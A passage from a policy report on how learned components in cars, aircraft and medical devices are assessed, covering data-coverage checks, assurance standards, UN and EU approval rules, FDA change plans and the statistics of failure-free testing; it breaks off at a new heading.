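The assessor then breaks the results down by condition and by the type of person affected. Suppose a detector finds 99% of 9,500 pedestrians in daylight and 60% of 500 at night. Its overall score is 97%, even though it misses 40% of pedestrians at night. For a medical model, the assessor would compare results by age, sex, ethnicity and hospital, because a model trained at a university hospital may do worse on rural patients or military veterans. The National Academies committee wants lower error rates where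 a mistake would do more harm, so one target for the whole system is not enough. It also wants the network's stated confidence to be accurate. If the network gives a 99% probability that a pedestrian will stay within a certain area, pedestrians should stay there 99% of the time.

Robustness tests check whether small changes to the input change the result. Testers can add noise, dirt on the lens or a sticker on a road sign. They can also cut a pedestrian out of one picture and paste them onto another background, which would expose a network that had learned to recognise pavements rather than pedestrians. Networks remain seriously vulnerable to deliberate attacks. The committee found that the best methods on RobustBench, a public benchmark that tests classifiers on images altered to fool them, had not got much beyond 70% accuracy.

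Since errors will remain, the assessor examines the safeguards that operate while the system is running. One is a novelty detector, which should raise an alarm when a camera image is unlike the training data. The detector can miss new kinds of object because networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in features the network never learned to represent, the detector will not flag it. Developers can test the detector on objects they held back from training, but they cannot know before release whether those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter.

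Another safeguard is to monitor the safety case's assumptions in service. Locherer and colleagues propose an indicator that trips when a person detector misses somebody in five successive frames. A car could find many such gaps in its own records, because a pedestrian detected in one second and again in the next was presumably there in between. Someone the car never detected leaves no such gap, so the developer also needs other sources, such as a second sensor or reports of collisions and near misses.

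Finally, the assessor has to establish that the tested network is the one in the product. Developers usually train the network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a small one in the vehicle or aircraft, and the conversion can slightly change its outputs. Retraining is a larger change because it can alter every weight. Unlike with a revised line of code, engineers cannot trace which requirements retraining affects, so they have to repeat the tests under every condition. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in service.

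### A worked example of data coverage

EASA suggests one way to check whether data are complete. The developer divides the possible inputs into cells according to the conditions that matter, then counts the examples in each cell. For a pedestrian detector, for example, four lighting conditions, three weather conditions and five kinds of road user make 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 cells. The table shows invented counts for its training data. Each separate encounter counts once, even if it consists of 300 frames of one person crossing the road.

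| Lighting and weather | Adult on foot | Child on foot | Wheelchair user | Cyclist | Person pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 9,200 | 2,100 | 310 | 4,800 | 420 |
| Day, rain | 2,400 | 380 | 45 | 900 | 60 |
| Day, snow | 700 | 120 | 4 | 90 | 8 |
| Dusk, dry | 2,600 | 520 | 70 | 1,300 | 110 |
| Dusk, rain | 800 | 95 | 9 | 240 | 14 |
| Dusk, snow | 210 | 22 | **0** | 18 | **0** |
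| Night with street lamps, dry | 3,100 | 260 | 55 | 1,100 | 130 |
| Night with street lamps, rain | 900 | 48 | 6 | 210 | 12 |
| Night with street lamps, snow | 160 | 5 | **0** | 11 | **0** |
| Night without lamps, dry | 340 | 12 | **0** | 85 | 3 |
| Night without lamps, rain | 70 | **0** | **0** | 9 | **0** |
| Night without lamps, snow | 15 | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The assessor finds gaps in the data by counting encounters for each combination of conditions, because totals for single conditions can hide them. Here the developer could truthfully report about 34,000 encounters, including 499 with wheelchair users, 1,363 in snow and 534 on unlit roads at night, but 12 of the 60 combinations have no encounters at all. None of the 499 encounters with wheelchair users took place on an unlit road at night. If the developer's own requirement was at least 100 encounters per combination,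 another 23 combinations fall short and only 25 pass.

The assessor should also check the filled cells by viewing a sample of pictures from each doubtful one. If the developer sorted pictures by clock time, some of the "dusk" pictures may show broad daylight. The 45 wheelchair users in the rain may all be the same employee, filmed on one afternoon. The assessor then repeats the whole count for the test data, where an empty cell means that nobody knows how the detector performs in those conditions.

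The developer has several ways to deal with an empty cell:

- Collect the missing examples, if necessary by staging them on a closed track.
- Create artificial pictures. EASA accepts synthetic data as a supplement but would ideally have real data in the test set, since a network that does well on simulated snow may do worse in real snow.
- Narrow the operating conditions. Excluding unlit roads at night removes eight of the empty cells, and excluding snow removes the other four. The car must then be able to recognise snow and unlit roads, and do something safe when it meets them.
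- Show that something else covers the gap, such as an infrared sensor tested on wheelchair users in the dark.

Narrowing the conditions would leave 30 cells, none of them empty, but ten cells would still have fewer than 100 encounters each. All ten involve children, wheelchair users or people pushing bicycles. Whichever remedy the developer chooses, a retrained network must be tested in all the remaining cells. The number of test cases needed to support a particular miss rate must be calculated separately, and for low rates it is far more than 100.

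Even a full table covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list, and the list cannot grow very long. Five more conditions with four values each, such as road type, clothing and the angle of the sun, would turn 60 cells into 61,440. For images, EASA says it is impossible to codify every possible background. A research project for the agency concluded that completeness has to be assessed case by case, with several methods and usually a good deal of expert judgement. One of these methods plots the images so that similar ones lie close together. Experts then look for empty areas on the plot, which may reveal a gap that nobody had thought of.

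Filling the cells can also conflict with reflecting real traffic. A developer who adds 100 wheelchair users in snow makes the data more complete, but also makes such people far more common in the data than on the road. That is reasonable for training, and the National Academies committee recommends that developers build up rare scenarios so that the network does not learn common scenarios at the expense of rare ones. To set the network's confidence levels, however, developers need data that closely match what the system will encounter in use. An assessor therefore has to ask what each data set is for before objecting to its proportions.

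### The main methods and their status

| Method | Applies to | Edition or status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | First edition, 2022 | A search for situations that cause harm without a fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024 | Safety requirements and evidence for the AI itself |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | Third edition, 2023 | A safety case with an independent assessment |
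| AMLAS | Learned components in autonomous systems | Guidance 2021, journal version 2025 | A step-by-step safety case for one component |
| EASA's learning assurance | Aviation | Second issue 2024, third proposed in June 2026 | Objectives for data, training and verification |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft | A planned common standard for Europe and America |

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. If the developer knows that low sun blinds the camera, for example, engineers can improve the camera or restrict its use. The developer must search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving on real roads. The search can reduce their number but has no clear end point, so somebody must judge when the remaining risk is low enough.

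ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI and its data in more detail. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Locherer and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, like UL 4600, requires the developer to write an assurance argument, which is another name for a safety case. Carmakers use both ISO documents alongside ISO 26262.

UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case that covers the whole vehicle or product. It does not prescribe a particular sensor or number of test miles. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, which helps an assessor notice what a developer has left out. The standard requires an independent assessment of the safety case but, like the older standards, lets the assessor work for the same company as the developers if the assessor is sufficiently independent of them.

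AMLAS, a method from the University of York, takes a single learned component through six stages. The developer sets the scope, turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, and then assures the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the real system. For the data stage, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) lists what the developer should produce, including the data requirements, a report justifying them, a log of how the data was generated, and separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification. An assessor can ask for these by name. Each stage also has a template for its part of the safety case. If the component fails verification, the developer may have to go back and collect more data.

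The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page links to published examples, including a pedestrian emergency brake and an AI system that advises on sepsis treatment. These examples are evidence that developers can use the method on realistic components, but showing that systems with an AMLAS safety case hurt fewer people would require a comparison with systems built without one. Paterson and colleagues designed the method mainly for networks that learn from labelled data and then stay fixed, so it does not directly apply to large language models.

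EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the steps that give adequate confidence that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. One objective requires the developer to establish a limit on the difference between the error measured during development, *E*<sub>in</sub>, and the error expected in operation, *E*<sub>out</sub>. If a network misses 2% of runways in development and the developer can show that |*E*<sub>out</sub> − *E*<sub>in</sub>| is at most one percentage point, an assessor can expect it to miss no more than 3% in service. The limit holds only if the development data resemble the conditions in service, and for large networks the classical formulas often give limits too loose to be useful. EASA acknowledges that it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of its hardest objectives. Under its 2024 guidance, it will initially accept no learned components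 at levels A or B, where a failure could kill people.

EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue that would also cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation on the proposal closed in August 2026.

ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to become the equivalent of DO-178C for learned components. EUROCAE and SAE International, European and American standards bodies for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a publication target of June 2026. The standard was still a draft in early December 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a new target of 31 December 2026, with worked use cases and other supporting documents to follow in June 2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition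 will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on anything for A or B.

They also report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The objection is reasonable. DO-178C already doesn't explain why meeting more process objectives should lower the failure rate, and the link is even weaker for a network, because a developer can document every training step and still get a bad detector. But measurements on the finished network are only as good as the test data, and an assessor can judge that data only by examining how the developer collected it. An audit therefore needs to cover both the development process and the finished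 network.

### Approving changes in advance

Developers of learned components often want to retrain them, and a full new approval each time could take longer than the retraining. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The maker can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

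The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan for changing an AI device describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the sepsis alarm, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new records from the same kinds of ward. The protocol could require a test set that the training team has never seen, and forbid release if the new version detects fewer cases in any age group or gives noticeably more false alerts. The assessment might consider whether a change in how often the alarm sounds would confuse nurses. Extending the alarm to newborns would fall outside this plan, so the maker would have to apply again.

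Under the plan, FDA reviewers examine the test and its pass mark earlier, before anyone has trained the new version, which makes it harder for the maker to pick a convenient test afterwards. But the maker then runs the test, judges the result and releases the update itself. Inspectors can look at the records later, but by then patients may already have been exposed to a faulty version. If the plan's test set lacks some group of patients, no update under the plan will be tested on that group. An independent body that held the test data would remove much of this weakness, though it would take time and money.

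### What the National Academies found missing

The 2025 National Academies study concluded that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards because they rely on statistical methods that discount rare events. It listed ten research gaps, several of which concern tools an assessor would need for the job described above.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a conventional program never enters a dangerous state. Researchers have proved similar properties for neural networks, but mostly for small ones that classify tiny images. The committee judged these methods to be "orders of magnitude behind" the networks used for perception. The proofs also tend to cover simple changes to the input, such as a slight alteration of each pixel, and nobody can describe a snowstorm in those terms. Verification therefore has to rely largely on testing.

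Testing also has gaps. The committee found few public data sets for safety-critical tasks, and the kind it wants would need to include a rating of how much harm an error could do in each scenario. Developers also lack good tools for working out what data they need. Methods that show which part of a picture led to an answer can reveal that a network relies on the background, but they take a lot of labour.

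The largest gap is in evaluating the whole system where people use it. Most research measures how accurately a model does its own task, so an auditor can give a precise accuracy figure for a detector but can say much less about the car that uses it. The committee found little in the literature, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate learned components within a larger system, or how to keep evaluating them in operation. Researchers have also hardly studied whether such systems recover from unpredicted events.

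These findings are an expert committee's judgement, not a measurement, and some of the tools may improve quickly. But better tools would not solve one problem the committee points out, which is that some assumptions cannot be checked before release, above all the assumption that the test data contain the important kinds of novelty.

### Adapting the old standards or replacing them

Those who would adapt the existing standards can point out that most of a safety audit does not depend on how the software was made. Engineers still have to list the hazards, set an integrity level and arrange for other parts of the system to contain a mistake. The FAA's policy is to use new methods only where existing ones are clearly insufficient, and it has tried this on a real product, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins submitted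 the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the current rules. Cofer, who co-wrote the account of this project, works for Collins and so has an interest in it, but the agreement is on record.

The project also shows that success so far is limited. The function is at level D, and a pilot can ignore a poor suggestion. The runway sign reader, at level C, likewise depended on safeguards around it.

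Paterson and colleagues take the opposing view that established methods for assuring software do not apply to learned components, which need dedicated methods. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, extend the criticism to safety cases. Traditional safety cases depend on engineers knowing the system's boundaries and the ways it can fail, and on the approved version staying the same. Developers of general-purpose AI often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may change a model without notifying the companies that build on it. This argument is strong for systems built on large language models but weaker for a pedestrian detector with fixed weights and a single task, whose maker controls every update.

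The two camps are closer in practice than they sound. ED-324 leaves DO-178C unchanged and adds a new layer for the learned component, and AMLAS starts from safety requirements that engineers derive as usual. The camps mainly disagree about how much such additions can achieve. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, conclude only that a combination of extensions may go some way towards reducing the gaps between AI and conventional systems. That seems about right for now. Where a person or a conventional safeguard can catch the component's errors, adapted standards give an assessor a workable basis for approval. A driverless car on an unlit road may have neither, and no published method yet establishes how much evidence about its detector would be enough.

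## Where the law requires an outside assessor

The law in each country and industry determines who decides whether the evidence for a system is good enough. Four arrangements cover most safety-critical AI.

| Legal model | Example | Who must be convinced before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | Cars in the EU, Japan and South Korea | A government authority, often with help from a testing organisation it has designated |
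| Notified body | Higher-risk medical devices in the EU | An organisation designated by an EU state, which the maker chooses and pays |
| Agency review | Most higher-risk medical devices in the US | Staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Self-certification | Cars in the US | Only the maker |

A briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains that EU authorities must test and approve a vehicle model before anyone may sell it, while in the United States the manufacturer itself declares that the same model meets the rules.

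The table exaggerates the differences a little. An approval authority may rely heavily on tests that the maker ran. An agency can delegate reviews to the maker's own employees, as happens in aircraft certification. A maker that certifies its own system can still face a recall or a lawsuit. The biggest difference is that only under the fourth model may the maker sell a system that no outsider has examined.

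### An approval under UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake while the driver stays responsible, such as the Tesla system that the Dutch authority has approved. The original version, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), took effect in September 2024. UNECE hosts the forum where governments negotiate vehicle rules. Approval depends on an audit of the maker's documents, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale.

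The maker applies to a type approval authority and submits a representative vehicle with a formal package of documents. Under Annex 3, which governs the audit, this package describes the system's functions, inputs, outputs and limits. It also sets out the "safety concept", the measures that should keep the car safe both when a part fails and when every part works. The maker keeps a second, confidential set of documents, which includes the analysis of how the system behaves under each hazard or fault. It must open this set to inspection, for example at its engineering offices.

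The assessor may therefore have to read the hazard analysis, probably the most useful document, on the company's premises. This protects trade secrets and is far better than no access, but it limits how long the assessor can study the analysis and whom they can consult about it. Authorities in other countries that accept the approval may never see the analysis.

At the inspection, the authority must confirm that the analysis covers subjects including broken parts, interactions with the car's other systems, cyberattacks, foreseeable misuse by the driver, and situations, like those in ISO 21448, where a system with no fault misinterprets its surroundings. The authority then picks some hazards itself and checks whether the maker's explanation is "understandable, logical" and whether the maker has completed suitable validation plans. An explanation can be understandable and logical but wrong,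 so the value of this check depends heavily on which hazards the authority picks.

The authority also selects and tests some of the system's functions, using the maker's own procedures unless the regulation prescribes others. It must simulate a fault in at least one unit, for instance by replacing a radar's signal with a false one, and check how the car reacts. Annex 3 excludes simultaneous failures of several units from this check, so the authority will not test what happens when a camera and a radar fail together, though the maker's analysis might cover it.

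Annex 3 also requires a process audit, in which the maker must show that it has effective procedures for managing safety from design to operation, that it follows them, and that its suppliers have similar ones. It must also show that it carries out "periodic independent internal process audits", so the outside assessor relies partly on the maker's own auditors, who have the weaknesses of any internal audit department.

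### Three ways to word a requirement

The drafters of Regulation 171 recognised that an assessor cannot check every requirement in the same way, so they used three different wordings.

"The system shall" introduces a requirement that the system must always meet. For example, if the car cancels a lane change, it shall alert the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. A tester can trigger a cancelled lane change, and if the car doesn't give both signals, the system does not comply.

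"The system shall aim to" introduces a requirement that the system should generally meet, although circumstances may sometimes prevent it. For example, the system shall aim to respect right-of-way rules when turning at a junction. If the system fails to give way during a test, the maker may still get approval, but must explain the failure and satisfy the authority that the system remains free from unreasonable risk.

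"The system shall be designed to" introduces a requirement that an assessor can check more easily by examining the design than by watching the car. For example, the system shall be designed to respond to traffic lights and stop signs when turning. According to Annex 3, "testing of system performance is not a comprehensive way to verify" such a requirement. A car that stops at all 50 red lights on a test route might still fail to stop when a lorry hides half the light, or when low sun makes red and amber look alike. No authority could stage every such combination, so the assessor has to find out how the system locates a light, what it does when detection is uncertain, and how it alerts the driver. As with "shall aim to", a maker whose system falls short can try to justify the result.

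This works well only if the assessor can read the design, and an assessor cannot read a network's weights. The third wording describes the limits of testing accurately, but it offers only a partial alternative for learned components.

The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable situations. This is a sensible standard, but there are few miles to compare before sale, so the authority has to use judgement, and two competent authorities could reasonably disagree.

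### What the maker must report

After approval, the maker must monitor the system and report "safety-critical occurrences" to the authority. These are collisions in which somebody needs medical help or an airbag or similar device deploys. The duty applies if the system was on at the time or within the five seconds before the collision, so the maker must report a crash even if the system switched itself off three seconds earlier.

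The first notice need only give the time, place and type of accident, and the maker must send it "as soon as practical". The maker then investigates whether the system was involved. If the system was probably a cause, the maker must tell the authority about any planned changes to its design. If a remedy is necessary, the authority informs its counterparts in other countries.

At least once a year, the maker also reports the number of equipped vehicles, the distance they covered with the system active, the known safety-critical occurrences, and how often the system shut itself off because it had a fault or had reached its limits. The distance is important because 20 crashes in ten million kilometres is 100 times the crash rate of 20 in a billion.

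These duties give the authority much better information than it had at approval, but the maker collects nearly all of it and makes the first judgement about the cause of each crash. A near miss in which nobody is injured and no airbag deploys does not count as a safety-critical occurrence. The authority can ask the maker about crashes it hears of elsewhere, which provides some check on missing reports.

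The maker must also tell the authority about every modification to the approved type. The authority can extend the approval, ask for further tests or require a new approval. For a system that receives software updates over the air, this decision may matter as much as the original approval.

### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

Regulation 171 depends on an attentive driver. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, adopted rules for systems that do all the driving within their operating conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that these systems include driverless vehicles and cars that let a person look away on a motorway but may ask them to take over.

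Countries voted on the rules twice, once for each of two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first vote and approved the rules unanimously. Once a vehicle has approval in one of these countries, the maker can sell it in the others without further checks. In the second vote, 13 countries, including the US, China and Canada, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. The 1998 version is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into law.

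The binding version, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July that gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object to block it, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

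The new rules have four main parts:

- The maker must run a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life. In the January draft that Sidley describes, independent auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically.
- The maker must show that its test environments, including simulations, are credible. The authority can demand a demonstration or more tests.
- The maker must submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
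- After sale, the maker must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety events and report them. A recorder on each vehicle stores data relevant to safety.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The driving requirements are mostly qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

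The lack of fixed tests is reasonable, since a maker could tune a network to pass a known test. But it makes the assessor's competence much more important, because the draft guidance would leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance would let makers explain how they apply this standard and would not treat any one method as better. One maker might use crash statistics, and another might model how a careful driver would react in particular situations. The assessor would have to notice if the statistics included drunk or speeding drivers, which would make the comparison too easy.

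Other drafts from April and May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), deal with testing. The assessor's confirmatory tests may take place in simulation and may go beyond the declared operating conditions. People who try out the system should resemble its expected users, so a maker should not test it only on its own engineers. The maker must find the root cause of any crash during its road tests or the assessor's confirmatory tests and, if the system contributed, must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. The drafters also recommended a standard for the competence and impartiality of test laboratories but left accreditation optional, so an independent authority may be judging results from the maker's own unaccredited laboratory.

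Mutual recognition can spare dozens of countries from repeating a good assessment, but it could also let a dangerous system into all of them if one authority is weak. In January 2026 the Swiss representative asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also applied to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it, according to a report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

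In October 2026 the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, along with amendments to the audit provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The recovery plan addresses the danger that one faulty software update could make thousands of cars fail at once. The international motoring federation, FIA, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the start of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

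### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires an outside assessor for fewer systems than people often assume. Under Article 6, an AI system is "high-risk" if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product already requires a third party to assess it. The Act adds requirements such as those on data, records, human oversight and accuracy, and the third party, called a notified body, checks them during its existing assessment.

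The Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but EU lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write new rules under vehicle and aviation law.

The AI Act also classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but the developer assesses its compliance without a notified body. This applies even to software that keeps a city's gas pressure within safe limits, which could hurt far more people than many medical devices. Sector laws may still require outside approval.

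Amendments in 2026 moved the deadline for the infrastructure group from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, the notified body's duties come from the older product laws.

The main such law for medical software is the Medical Device Regulation. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, or in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software in all three classes must be assessed by a notified body. A sepsis alarm could plausibly belong in class IIb or class III, depending partly on how the maker describes its purpose. The class matters because the notified body must examine the technical documentation of every class III device, but only a sample for many class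 IIa and IIb devices. Most class I devices, including some simple health software, need only the maker's own declaration.

The notified body also audits the maker's quality management, carries out regular surveillance and makes unannounced visits. A certificate lasts at most five years. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, so the commercial pressure described earlier still exists. But the designating authority can restrict or withdraw the body's right to issue certificates.

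From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and such systems when they are built into a machine. A camera system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close clearly needs an outside assessor if it adapts its behaviour as it runs. The wording fits less clearly if the maker trained the network once and then fixed its weights, even though a fixed network can also miss a worker. A manufacturer in doubt would be wise to ask a notified body early.

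### Medical devices and cars in the US

FDA staff decide whether a medical device that needs review can be sold. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices that need review take an easier route, in which the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. An AI device can get clearance this way without a clinical trial. Some software that merely supports a clinician's decision does not need FDA review.

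Unlike notified bodies, FDA reviewers do not compete for the maker's business, which is an advantage. But they work mainly from data that the maker submits, so their independence does not make up for gaps in those data.

Carmakers must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, but they certify this themselves and need no outside approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. Many of its standards assume that a car has a driver and the usual controls. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a study of how 81 of the standards apply to new designs, especially automated ones. A standard may specify how well the brakes work without covering whether the car recognises a pedestrian.

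Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force. Some states fill part of the gap. California, for example, requires permits. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

The American vote for the UN rules did not change US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for incorporating such rules, and to explain in writing if it finds it cannot. Sidley thinks the US "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may influence regulators and companies.

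The reason for this is legal as well as political. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, so a carmaker can run the prescribed test on its own car and NHTSA can repeat it to check the maker's declaration. A safety case cannot be checked this way, because someone has to judge whether its argument is convincing. If the US adopted the UN rules but kept self-certification, the maker would be judging its own argument, and much of the benefit of writing one would be lost. Inside Global Tech notes that the 1998 version allows for a designated assessor, but Congress or NHTSA would have to choose the assessor.

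In the meantime, the US government relies heavily on crash reports. NHTSA has asked for a three-year renewal of its reporting requirements for automated and driver-assistance systems, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on critical information. These reporting duties resemble those in Regulation 171, but the reports may be the first evidence any US federal official sees about a system.

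### Capacity and delay

An outside assessment takes time, and there are few assessors. In 2025 about 50 notified bodies served the EU under the Medical Device Regulation. Getting a certificate has commonly taken more than a year, according to European Commission surveys. Governments have repeatedly extended the transition period because many existing devices would otherwise have lost their certificates. Older devices that meet the conditions can now stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class.

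The FDA aims to decide on ordinary clearances within 90 days and on most premarket approvals within 180. It doesn't count the time it spends waiting for companies to answer questions, so these figures are not directly comparable with the European ones. In the 2026 fiscal year, its standard fees were about $26,000 for a clearance and $579,000 for a premarket approval, with reductions for small companies. Notified bodies must publish their own standard fees, which vary. In both places, the fee may be a small part of the total cost because companies also pay for studies, documentation and staff.

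Critics of mandatory assessment argue that delay can cause deaths. If a sepsis alarm would save 100 lives a year, then 100 people it could have saved will die during a one-year wait for a certificate. Nobody can identify these people, so officials may worry more about approving a bad product than about delaying a good one. Small companies may give up, and hospitals will then never get their products. For cars, there is also pressure from international competition. The US Department of Transportation has described NHTSA's recent work on automated driving as part of "a race with China to out-innovate".

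This argument assumes that the alarm works, which is what the assessor is supposed to find out. Suppose a flawed alarm would cause 50 deaths a year, because nurses rely on it and check patients less often, and the hospitals would take four years to discover this. A one-year review that always caught the flaw would prevent 200 deaths if the alarm was flawed, but the delay would lead to 100 deaths if it worked. The review would save lives on average if the chance that the alarm works was below two in three. If assessors caught only half of the flawed alarms, that chance would have to be below one in two.

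These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what both sides need to know. Waiting times show how long a review delays products. Its benefit depends on how many products are dangerous, how often assessors catch them, and how quickly people would notice the harm without a review. A slow review that catches few dangerous products is hard to justify, even if the assessor is completely independent.

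Regulators can also reduce the delay without dropping the assessment. They can first approve a system for a few hospitals or for daylight driving, then extend the approval as evidence comes in. They can agree to planned changes in advance, as the FDA does for devices that will be retrained, or accept another country's approval. Governments could also pay for more assessors, though training people who understand both safety engineering and machine learning will take years.

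## How much confidence tests and a second opinion can give

An outside assessment is worth the delay only if it adds something to what the maker's own tests show. The most direct evidence of safety is a long run of tests without a failure, and simple arithmetic shows how long the run must be to support a given claim.

### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

Suppose a driverless car causes deaths at a rate of *p* per mile. The chance that it drives one mile without a death is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for small *p* is almost exactly *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, engineers need a death-free run so long that a car with rate *p* would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the run must be about 3/*p* miles long.

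Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

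The same formula covers the other systems in this report:

| Claim | Failure-free test for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| A reactor shutdown fails at most once in 500 demands | 1,500 demands |
| A detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters |
| A car has at most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| A car has at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
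| Flight software fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A careful company could complete the first two tests. But to test the detector, it would need 3,000 encounters in each combination of conditions its claim covers. If the detector finds all of 100 wheelchair users in the rain, that shows only that it probably misses fewer than 3% of them.

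The car figures are for showing only that the car is no worse than the average driver, which is easier than showing that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car that was really 20% safer would need to drive 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving that it was safer at all, and a car that was 5% safer would need 215 billion. The benchmark also changes, since the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Crashes and injuries are more common than deaths, so the statistics on them become useful much sooner. A commercial fleet can eventually cover hundreds of millions of miles, but its passengers and other road users are then part of the test.

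For aircraft, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines a requirement that software fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run the software for about ten billion hours to expect a single failure, which would take 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar answer by a different method. It shows that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a billion hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another billion without failing.

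Some systems avoid this problem because they rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system responds to one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check the same requirement in 16 days. Faster computers have since made long simulated tests possible for more systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this but pointed out that other doubts then matter more. The simulator may not behave like the real world. If a driving simulator draws rain badly, for example, simulating a billion miles won't correct the error. The "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each result was correct, may also be wrong.

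### Whether an update restarts the count

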